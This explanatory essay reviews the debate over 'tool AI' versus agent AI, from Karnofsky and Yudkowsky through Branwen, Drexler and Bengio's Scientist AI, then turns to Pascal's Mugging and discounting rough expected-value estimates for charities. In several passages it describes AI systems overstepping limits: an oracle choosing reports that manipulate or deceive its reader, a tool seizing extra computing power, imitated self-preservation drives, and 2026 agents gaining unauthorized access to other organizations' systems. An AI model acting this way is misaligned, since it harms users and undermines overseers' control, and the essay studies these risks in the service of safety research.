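3. **Safety.** A tool AGI would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent AGI.
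4. **Help with agents.** If people still wanted a Friendly agent, a tool AGI could help them design one, and would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness theory irrelevant.

He concluded that the Institute was recommending a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

The safety premise provides the feedback loop that Karnofsky had found missing from the Institute's plan, because a tool's mistakes would appear in its report before they affected the world. Researchers could also use the tool to test designs for agents, by asking it what a machine with a proposed utility function would do and dropping the function if they disliked the answer.

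Karnofsky believed that a tool AGI was possible, but he was not highly confident that all intelligence works by listing actions and scoring them before performing any. For instance, someone might build an AGI by copying a human brain without understanding it, and such a machine might have no tool mode. But it also wouldn't have a utility function for anyone to design, so Friendliness theory would not help.

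The argument also makes three separate claims: that tool AI is possible, that it is safer than agent AI, and that people will build it. Even if the first two are true, people might build agents anyway, and the safer design would then do no good. Supporters of the Institute had raised this problem and two others with Karnofsky before he wrote the post, and he answered all three.

Many of the people Karnofsky was answering expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought that such a program had to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could improve for a fixed number of rounds, or up to a set level, and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected that any software capable of the necessary improvements would already be a powerful AGI that people could use as a tool.

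Others pointed out that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's definition treats the data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report this and describe how it would collect it. Once the tool's proposals for one kind of task had proved reliable, people could drop some of their checks for that kind of task.

Finally, some people told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that a programmer willing to release an untested agent out of greed would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. If that was the danger, he argued, the world needed security measures to stop people from launching such agents.

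Karnofsky then complained about the Institute's published work. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay by Yudkowsky, came closest to discussing tools. It argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because finding a good answer among all possible answers takes a powerful search. In his objection, which a LessWrong user reposted in full as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky calls the passage vague and says that it doesn't explain why a powerful search couldn't run in tool mode, as other software does. Muehlhauser had counted the tool argument among the complaints that were wrong but still unanswered.

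Readers of the reposted objection mostly disputed the claim that people would build tools rather than agents. They listed trading programs, autopilots and guided missiles, and pointed out that someone with a tool AGI would have nearly everything needed for an agent. One reader joked about relying on a human to check the tool's plans. In the joke, a user asks for peace on earth, the tool says to press Enter to achieve it, and two years later only crickets and sunshine are left. Human approval protects people only to the extent that the tool's report shows what the plan would do.

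### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky accepted that a planning Oracle that never modified itself might turn out to be the best design. But he thought it was much harder to make safe than it sounded, that it was not the obvious solution Karnofsky took it for, and that building one would require the same specialists as building a Friendly agent.

Yudkowsky began with the program from the Tallinn emails. Karnofsky thought that one of its functions needed a breakthrough, but Yudkowsky counted four: understanding what its user wants, predicting the results of actions with a model of the world, finding a good plan without trying every plan, and explaining the plan to a person. He called these functions "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

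A planner can't try every plan, as Karnofsky's loop does, because the number of plans grows too fast with the number of steps. If a plan has 20 steps and each step offers 10 choices, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Route planners avoid this by searching selectively. Yudkowsky said he would start with A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide what to explore first. If that was too slow, he would use a weighted version, which guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. General planning allows no such guarantee, so the plan a machine finds depends on how it searches as well as on its utility function. People who checked only the utility function would miss part of what determined the plan.

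He also doubted that a planner this strong could be as simple as a route finder. People needed about 30 years and new mathematics and programs to find a method that solves any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A machine that matched them would have to do research and write programs of its own. Karnofsky's idea that someone might copy the brain's method of prediction and run it on faster hardware leaves this out, because people get their best results by inventing tools that work differently from their brains.

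#### The report as a source of danger

Karnofsky had treated the report as harmless. Yudkowsky pointed to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The full explanation for a move it recommends is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning Oracle recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If the builders told the machine to prefer plans that people understand, it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

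He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he can't get rid of it, that he will certainly die soon, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong discussion from the same year, explained why a program might score this as a success. Its builders believed that a machine that only answers questions was safe, so they asked it for answers that were technically correct and cheap. The program doesn't aim at the suicide, which affects the score only by making the prediction correct.

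If the builders reward good outcomes instead of correct predictions, the machine may tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to a good outcome. If they reward the patient's happiness, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky used these examples to show that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that programmers would still have to turn into mathematics. He didn't say that any of these failures was certain.

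Karnofsky could fairly object that his tool finds the best action and displays it by a fixed method, rather than choosing its report this way. But a commenter on the reposted objection had noticed that the danger could arise earlier, in the prediction function. When the program evaluates an action, it might predict what would happen if people carried the action out, or what would happen if the program printed it. In the second case, the predicted outcome includes the reader's reaction, and the program may give the highest score to a statement that works by frightening or misleading him. The tool's safety therefore depends on which prediction it makes, and Karnofsky's sketch doesn't specify this.

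#### Ordinary software and specialist skills

Yudkowsky disputed the premise about existing practice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for human approval. He argued that people overestimate how common interactive software is because it is the software they mostly notice. Programs are made to consult people when the advice is worth the delay and expense, which it usually isn't.

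He added that famous AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not come up with tool AI as the obvious solution, and that the leading textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without proposing it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the Institute had neglected something obvious, but it has no bearing on whether tools are safer.

Yudkowsky's reply about skills mattered more for a donor. Karnofsky had argued that the Institute's work would be wasted if tools were the right approach. Yudkowsky thought tools and agents would be much alike internally. Both need a model of the world, and someone has to get the machine to identify its user within that model. He compared Karnofsky's view to saying that an expert who uses machine learning to sell oranges couldn't use it to sell bananas. If he was right, a capable Friendly AI team would be useful for either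 design, and its members would be the right people to choose between them.

### Karnofsky's answer in the comments

Karnofsky responded under the post and tried to make his proposal precise. He used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. If someone had an efficient approximation of AIXI, Karnofsky would write a program that computes AIXI's best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but contains no code for carrying it out. People would study the policy and adjust the utility function until the result looked safe and desirable. They would then carry out the policy by other means, and repeat these steps until they trusted the program enough to automate more of them. He claimed this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness first, because people could learn from experiments.

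Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the purpose Karnofsky wanted to give it. AIXI's goals refer only to the data it receives, such as a reward signal, and nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world. It predicts by combining an enormous number of possible programs, none of which needs to describe the world in terms a person would recognize.

He then asked how the program would report a plan's effects, using the example of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A report that listed every effect would never end, so the program has to select the important ones, which requires information on what people value. A tool without that information may leave a disaster out of its report. This argument is stronger than the example of the cheapest cure because it applies even if the program has no goal that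 depends on the reader's response.

Karnofsky thought programmers had solved similar problems many times, though he didn't call these ones trivial. He couldn't have understood the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could get the information he needed from the map. Developers usually build a program, look at what it does through an interface and improve it. He asked why developers of AGI should instead need proofs first.

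Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison with Google Maps, partly because everyone in these debates had a favourite analogy that supported their own conclusion. His example of software that was harder to understand was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be difficult to find out why it made a particular recommendation. He hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that doing so might be 30% of the total trouble. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good interfaces for inspecting its algorithm, and asked for real cases in which developers had needed to prove software safe before running it. Another reader suggested cryptography libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation code.

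Karnofsky and Yudkowsky left the disagreement unresolved. Yudkowsky's expectation that advanced AI would be hard to interpret has held up well. But developers have kept building systems and studying their behaviour, as Karnofsky said they would, without waiting for proofs.

### Would a tool remain a tool?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed tools alongside Oracles. He questioned whether tool AI could be kept separate from agent AI and whether it would be safe. His doubts on both points concerned the search for a plan, which can find a solution that meets the stated requirement in a way nobody intended. In one experiment he described, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Although no part of the process had desires, the search found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals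 from nearby computers. When the researchers first examined the circuit, they thought it shouldn't work.

Bostrom's other concern was the search process itself. A sufficiently advanced program may plan how to conduct its search, and more computing power would help with almost any search. If the program can obtain more, it may act on the world before it reports anything. This develops Tallinn's worry about the prediction function. The obvious precaution is to run the tool on fixed hardware with no outside connections, but its safety then depends on how well those limits hold, as with an AI in a box.

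Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, focused on the claim that people will build tool AIs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and later expanded, he argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially.

The commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can be sped up by improving one part of it. If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the task by a factor of at most 1/h. In Branwen's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so better software can at most double its speed. Human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Ten minutes of review is a small addition when a machine needs an hour to make a plan, but it is nearly all of the total time when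 the machine needs only a second.

People may also stop improving on a tool's advice. Branwen described "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked between moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If users can't judge a tool's advice, they either approve everything or make the decisions worse, and their review no longer provides the protection that the safety premise relies on.

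His more technical argument, about intelligence, is that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose only to communicate. If it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should therefore perform at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better. Branwen gave many examples of systems that improve by making choices: which part of an image to examine, which data to learn from next, how long to compute before answering. These examples count against a tool that passively processes whatever its owners give it. But choosing which part of an image to examine is different from sending an email or moving money, and a developer could allow the first without allowing the second. The commercial argument is therefore the stronger one against Karnofsky. Branwen acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, though he expected the pressure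 to build them to continue.

Branwen also used Karnofsky's favourite example, navigation apps, against his argument. So many drivers follow the apps' directions that they change the traffic the apps predict, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have complained that the apps make it worse. The apps only give directions, but when thousands of people follow them without thinking, giving advice is not very different from acting.

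Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, defended part of Karnofsky's picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that very general abilities could come from a large collection of AI services, each limited to a task such as translating, designing circuits or testing the designs. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goals. This supports the claim that an alternative to a unified AGI agent is possible. It also supports Karnofsky's answer on self-improvement, because the improvement would happen across an industry in which people could still intervene.

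However, some of Drexler's services aren't tools in Karnofsky's sense, because they act, though only on bounded tasks with limited time and resources. Drexler thought people would have little reason to build one all-purpose agent when services could do the same work. Branwen's argument suggests that customers will pay someone to join the services together and remove the delays between them, and Drexler's model doesn't prevent that.

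### The concession of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky had become less confident. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. He now thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions.

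Karnofsky's planner predicts the outcome of each action, scores it and selects the best. A reinforcement learner playing a video game can instead learn to go directly from what is on the screen to the next move. Its developers could have it print the move without making it, so in that sense reporting and executing are still separate. But there may be no list of predicted consequences to print with the move. The user would then get a recommendation with no explanation and have little basis for deciding whether to accept it.

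The concession therefore affects the case for tools' safety as well as the premise about existing practice, because a tool loses much of its safety advantage if people can't understand its reasons. Karnofsky said that he had recognized both possibilities earlier but had intuitively thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought the risk that the approach would prove infeasible was greater than he had believed. The distinction between tools and agents had also mattered to him because he had guessed that it explained why experts ignored the Institute.

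### From chat models to agents

For several years after the first chat models became popular in late 2022, Karnofsky's original prediction looked more accurate than his later concession. The models could write, program and answer questions in almost every field, but they had surprisingly little agency. They mostly produced text for a person to read, so a user who asked for a travel plan still had to book the hotel.

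The chat models reported instead of acting, as Karnofsky's definition of a tool required, but they didn't show a calculation with the scores of the alternatives. A model can explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Developers had also trained the models partly on people's ratings, so the wording of each answer depended on what earlier raters had liked. Yudkowsky had warned about machines that choose reports for their effect on the reader, and his warning fits these models better than it fits Google Maps.

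Agents became widely available in 2025 and 2026. A developer runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next step. This loop is very close to the master program that Tallinn described in May 2011, and it was about as easy to add as he expected. It also confirms that proposing an action is separable from carrying it out, because the same model can answer questions in one product and act in another. This separability makes tools possible, but it is also a reason they don't last, because developers can easily turn them into agents.

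*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Branwen's. It says that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but predicts that economic and practical pressure will reduce human oversight and push developers towards autonomy. It also argues that a question-answering model that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent, even though it can act only through text. By that definition, no tool AI was ever fully separate from the world. Karnofsky's definition is still useful, because software that needs a person to act on its text differs in practice from software that doesn't.

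*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how this difference affects mistakes. A chat model that misreads an instruction gives the user a wrong answer, while an agent that misreads one may change or delete something before anyone has looked. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gained access to other organizations' computer systems without authorization. Such incidents support Karnofsky's view that it is dangerous to let a machine act on its own conclusions. They are weaker evidence that equally capable tools would have been safe, since someone with bad intentions could have asked a tool how to break into the same systems.

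*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that a model only propose actions and that something outside the model authorize them. This restores a version of Karnofsky's gap between calculating and executing. Many coding agents already ask for permission before they run a command, and many users turn these requests off when they become tedious. Karnofsky imagined that people would remove checks carefully, one kind of task at a time, once they had evidence that the tool was reliable. People sometimes do, but impatience and competition can also lead them to remove checks.

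### Scientist AI

Some researchers responded to the spread of agents by trying to design powerful AI that would not be an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a system called Scientist AI. The system has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers include probabilities to show how uncertain they are.

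They foresee Scientist AI helping human researchers, checking the actions that agents propose, and assisting with research on how to build more intelligent AI safely. The last use is nearly the same as Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool could help people design a Friendly agent. The checking role is newer and is based on the expectation that other people will build agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the risk was too high.

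The proposal also addresses self-fulfilling predictions, as in the example of the cheapest cure. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this problem performativity and lists it among the fundamental difficulties with Oracles. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't influence anything. Frightening the patient can't make a prediction about that world more accurate, because in that world he never reads it. However, the answer may be wrong about the real world, where he does read it.

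Karnofsky thought a tool would have no goals because nobody had given it any. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that goals can enter during training without anyone intending it. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and a model that developers reward for pleasing people learns to influence them. The paper's design tries to prevent both. The training data record most texts as claims that somebody made, not as facts, so the system learns to explain what people say instead of repeating it. The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

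A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It compares the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, with and without the answer:

log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it stays silent) > α

If the difference is larger than the chosen threshold, α, the system withholds its answer. Suppose that answering would raise the probability of some disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 6.9, so a system with a threshold of 5 would withhold the answer.

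The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in this way. To cause a disaster, it would have to make many errors that fit together, and nothing in the training favours that pattern. For example, if a disaster needed 20 errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. But real errors may not be independent, because a single flaw in the data or the training could cause many of them. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't systematically push the predictor towards dangerous mistakes.

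The proof does not cover errors caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of the predictor. The paper specifies what the method for labelling claims and facts must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm. It also says the guarantees don't stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

Scientist AI therefore supports Karnofsky's idea better than he did, but it undermines his claim that a tool was the natural way to build AI. If its assumptions hold, a powerful tool is possible and is safer than an agent of similar ability, at least with respect to the risk of an AI having its own goals. But its designers need new training methods, a theory of how goals arise and a proof, and Yudkowsky had said from the start that a safe tool would need specialists in such problems. They also have to persuade companies that already sell agents to adopt it.

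Karnofsky's answer about a race for power doesn't fit these companies well. He had imagined a reckless programmer who would ignore any theory of Friendliness, and concluded that the remedy was security. Companies today build agents largely because customers will pay for finished work, and they also spend money on making the agents behave well. They would have good reason to use a reliable method of giving an AI the right goals if someone found one. The choice to build agents therefore makes research on value alignment more useful than Karnofsky allowed in 2012, even if the Institute's own theory was not the research they needed.

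## Does a tiny chance of success justify a donation?

Some of the Institute's supporters thought a donor didn't need to settle these disputes. They told Karnofsky that the Institute's arguments might be weak and its staff less capable than one would like, but its goal was so important that a donation made sense even if the chance of success was tiny. They were reasoning from expected value, which is the sum of what each possible outcome is worth multiplied by its probability. If a $1,000 donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing seven billion deaths, its expected value is seven lives. GiveWell at the time wanted health charities to save a life for under $1,000, so by this calculation the donation easily beats that standard, and beats it by far more if the donor also counts future generations.

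Karnofsky replied in the 2012 post that this was a form of Pascal's Mugging. In that thought experiment, which Yudkowsky named, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to hurt an unimaginably large number of people unless he is paid a few dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation. Karnofsky had a theory of the error, and he believed the question explained many of the differences between people who gave to GiveWell's top charities and people who gave to the Institute.

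### Discounting a rough estimate

He had set out the theory nine months earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples compares a new restaurant, with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, to an old one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With the same formula and figures, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the old one about 4.70.

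Nobody can count reviews for a charity, so Karnofsky used probability distributions instead, and Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. The donor starts with a prior, meaning what they would expect a donation to achieve before seeing any estimate for this particular charity. The prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Zero stands for an average donation. Someone then estimates that the donation is worth x, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of e. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

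adjusted value = x · s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 1 and x is 10, the estimate puts the charity ten standard deviations above average. If the estimate is about as reliable as the prior, with e = 1, the adjusted value is 5. If it is very rough, with e = 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1. The donor should halve the more reliable estimate and almost ignore the rough one, even though both give the same figure and neither is biased upwards.

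In Pascal's Mugging there is no evidence behind the claim, so Karnofsky supposed that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate, and set the error, e, equal to the estimate, x. The adjusted value is then x/(x² + 1). This reduces a claim of 1 to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, the more the stranger threatens, the less reason there is to pay him. Karnofsky thought people should react this way, since threats to harm one person do at least happen.

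This is a much larger discount than people usually apply. A supporter who assumes a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless might think this very cautious, but would still value a claim of 1,000,000 at 100. Karnofsky's formula values it at about 0.000001. He had work like the Institute's in mind, since one of his examples of the mistake was the argument that "any imaginable probability of success" makes charities that reduce extinction risk the best ones.

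Karnofsky didn't object to expected value as a goal. In a comment on the essay, Amodei explained that the objection was to pursuing it by writing down probabilities and payoffs, which are usually too hard to estimate. Karnofsky also said he trusted his intuitions about such cases more than the formula, and would probably keep them if the formula turned out to be wrong.

Another reason to distrust the highest estimate on a list is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler formally described in 2006. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) discusses the effect. If ten charities are equally good and a donor estimates each one with some random error, the charity that comes out on top will be one the donor has overestimated. Picking the highest figure therefore leads to disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. This is a reason to discount the highest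 estimate, but it doesn't establish by how much. Coverage Critic also argues that precise probabilities can't capture every kind of uncertainty, which is as much a problem for Karnofsky's formula as for the supporters' calculation.

### How much depends on the bell curve

A bell curve has very thin tails, so it treats extreme values as almost impossible. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought the bell curve was wrong for the mugger's case. Carl Shulman explained the problem in November 2011. Under a bell-curve prior, a charity more than four standard deviations above the median would be one in tens of thousands, and one more than seven above it would be one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical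 spending in rich ones. Someone who held such a prior could never accept this, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. Even in hindsight, they couldn't believe that the smallpox vaccine or the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields in poor countries, had done far more good than usual.

Shulman also derived what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. For a few million dollars a year over about two decades, astronomers had found 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs and checked whether they would hit the Earth. If humanity goes on to have an enormous future, that project was fantastically cost-effective. But under the prior, no charity can be that cost-effective. The prior therefore implies that humanity almost certainly has no enormous future, but it is absurd to think anyone could discover this by reflecting on how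 well charities usually do.

Karnofsky answered that he had used bell curves to keep the illustration simple, and that one could apply the same method to the logarithm of the number of lives saved. He thought the important question was whether the prior probability of an impact falls faster than its size rises. If each tenfold increase in impact makes it 100 times less likely, size multiplied by probability shrinks tenfold at each step, and enormous impacts add almost nothing to the expected value. If each tenfold increase makes it only five times less likely, the product doubles at each step, and the largest impacts dominate the expected value.

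Some priors behave in this second way. Physical laws that let one person affect an astronomical number of others need not be much more complicated than the laws we know, so a prior that favours simple laws will not make such power improbable enough to offset the number of people affected. Karnofsky expected every prior of this kind to have strange implications, including vulnerability to the mugger, but admitted he had no proof. He chose his own prior partly because it gave the answer he wanted. That is a reasonable way to describe an intuition, and he said the model illustrated his views but did not prove them. But someone who found the supporters' argument convincing would have little reason to accept his prior.

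Ord questioned the error term as well. He agreed that the error should grow with the claim, but perhaps only as half the claim or as its square root. Halving it changes little, since the adjusted value still falls once the claim exceeds 2. The square root makes more difference:

| Claim, x | Adjusted value if e = x | Adjusted value if e = √x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
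| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With the square root, a larger claim never lowers the adjusted value, but the value can't rise above 1, so the mugger fails in both columns. Karnofsky's reply to the supporters needs only a limit on how much an ungrounded claim can raise the adjusted value. The odder result, that a larger claim lowers the adjusted value, depends on his particular assumption about the error.

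Yudkowsky's objection was about where a low probability should come from. In January 2014 he and Muehlhauser had a long discussion with Karnofsky, which Open Philanthropy published as *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Yudkowsky accepted that people who are always wrong about unlikely disasters will do better by ignoring them, but asked what happens if some of the disasters are real. He imagined a lottery ticket that pays its holder a dollar and has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. Each ticket costs other people $10 on average, yet people who disregard small probabilities will buy every ticket they can.

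Large consequences don't make an event improbable. An asteroid's orbit, for example, doesn't depend on how many people it would kill. A donor can be suspicious of a claim because people who want money tend to exaggerate, and that suspicion may well grow with the size of the claim. But the donor still has to look at the evidence for the danger itself. Karnofsky's formula is a good guide when the only evidence is someone's word, but a poor one when there is direct evidence, such as telescope observations of an asteroid.

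Karnofsky also gave supporters an answer that did not depend on a theory of priors. He thought the Institute's work was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to reduce it. A tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe does not justify a donation if the chance of causing one is slightly larger, and the enormous stakes only strengthen the case against donating.

### Robustness instead of size

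Shulman's comments appeared under a follow-up essay, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, which Karnofsky published in November 2011. He asked there what a donor should do when every available estimate is rough. If the donor has K independent estimates that all come to x, and each has an error of x, the error of their average is only x/√K. With s = 1, the adjusted value becomes:

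Kx / (K + x²)

The adjusted value is highest when x equals √K, where it reaches √K/2. With a single rough estimate, it cannot exceed 0.5, however large the claim. Four estimates raise the limit to 1, and it takes 100 to raise it to 5. So when information is poor, another independent reason to believe in a charity raises its adjusted value more than a larger claim does.

Karnofsky doubted that multiple formal estimates for the same charity were ever close to independent, since they share data and simplifications. He preferred to examine a charity from different angles and check where its story might not match reality. Recalculating the Institute's stakes with a larger future population would therefore not have helped its case, while support from an AI researcher unconnected to it would have.

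Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Giving What We Can, doubted that any of this could make existential risk a worse cause than health in poor countries. He argued that any way to reduce the risk of extinction would have astronomical value, and he saw no reason to be shocked if people could slightly affect that risk. Karnofsky replied that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for a great many past projects, few of which had worked out. He said his prior was narrow enough that he considerably discounted claims like "1% chance of saving the world".

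In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (June 2014), Karnofsky made the case again with almost no mathematics and conceded that his earlier formal argument had shortcomings. A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker judges the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any perspective that is very uncertain, which Karnofsky called "sandboxing". With this limit, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

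His main example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches how to improve the odds of space colonization. Trying to be careful, the sequence thinker cuts the vaccination estimate by 50% twice, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various kinds of doubt. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is a small margin when the estimate includes all the people who might ever live on other planets. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccination charity because it has the better organization, the better track record for its type and more support from experts.

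Karnofsky worried that the sequence thinker guesses how much to cut her estimate using the same fallible judgement that produced it. He compared her to a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person should have a rule against acting on such arguments at all, rather than try to work out by what percentage to discount this one.

Karnofsky acknowledged that cluster thinking has a drawback. It can lead a donor to give equal weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which is an enormous mistake if the 200 billion figure is right. He also thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and understanding a subject deeply, and that the world needed more of it. He distinguished uncertain claims from very unlikely ones, so a high-stakes argument could still persuade him if further work made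 it less uncertain. This matters for what he did in 2016.

### What the Institute's leaders believed

The Institute's most prominent people agreed with Karnofsky that the tiny-chance argument was bad, as he noted in 2012, citing comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky under one of his posts. In the January 2014 conversation, Yudkowsky said that he had invented the term "Pascal's Mugging" and had not meant it as something people should give in to. He had also told a supporter of existential-risk work to stop using low-probability arguments. He thought of AI as "a mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability ...".

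Karnofsky had formed his impression in conversations with other people. When he told them that he disagreed with MIRI's strategy and was unimpressed by the organization, they would answer, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…". Some argued that because they had no idea whether a disaster would happen, they had to give it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. He found this absurd. The argument treats ignorance as evidence for a particular minimum probability, and it could be made equally well about any disaster. Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain to people what was wrong with it, and Karnofsky urged him to write the explanation up.

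They also discussed *Astronomical Waste*, an essay in which Bostrom argued that the future could contain so many lives that reducing existential risk should take priority over nearly everything else. Karnofsky complained that people cited it to show where to donate, although it didn't address whether anyone else was already doing the work. Yudkowsky reread it and thought it was correct as a standard for judging actions, but he could see why they might all now wish it had included a warning that charities focused on existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to meet that standard.

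So the disagreement with MIRI's leaders was mostly about AI. Yudkowsky asked whether their different expectations of how AI would develop could fully explain it, and Karnofsky thought that was possible. He still considered AGI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing" if it happened. But he called existential risks a great opportunity with too little funding, and said he would probably fund work on them even if he had less money than Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with GiveWell on its larger grants.

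Yudkowsky's high figure, however, was for the chance that AI would be the main problem, while the supporters were talking about a tiny chance that the Institute would succeed. A donor has to consider both probabilities. If a catastrophe is 50% likely and a donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, the case for donating still rests on a tiny probability and enormous stakes. The high figure does address the objection that the danger is far-fetched, provided there are good reasons for the figure.

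The two men still disagreed about method. Yudkowsky said that anyone who considers probabilities but ignores scale will end up with ordinary charity, helping whoever happens to be in front of them. Karnofsky answered that he did consider scale when the estimates behind it were robust, but he refused to let a speculative view override an equally plausible one "just because the made-up number in it is bigger". Five months later, in the essay on cluster thinking, he listed the long-term-future camp's views on the worst global risks among the ideas he had underestimated. He had taken them for naive chains of logic, but now believed that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realized.

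### Ten per cent and one in a million

A month before the AI decision, Karnofsky wrote in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because each would prevent an expected 500 deaths. In a talk transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017), he described ten big bets of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one does so well that the ten together are a good investment. Venture capitalists invest in much the same way.

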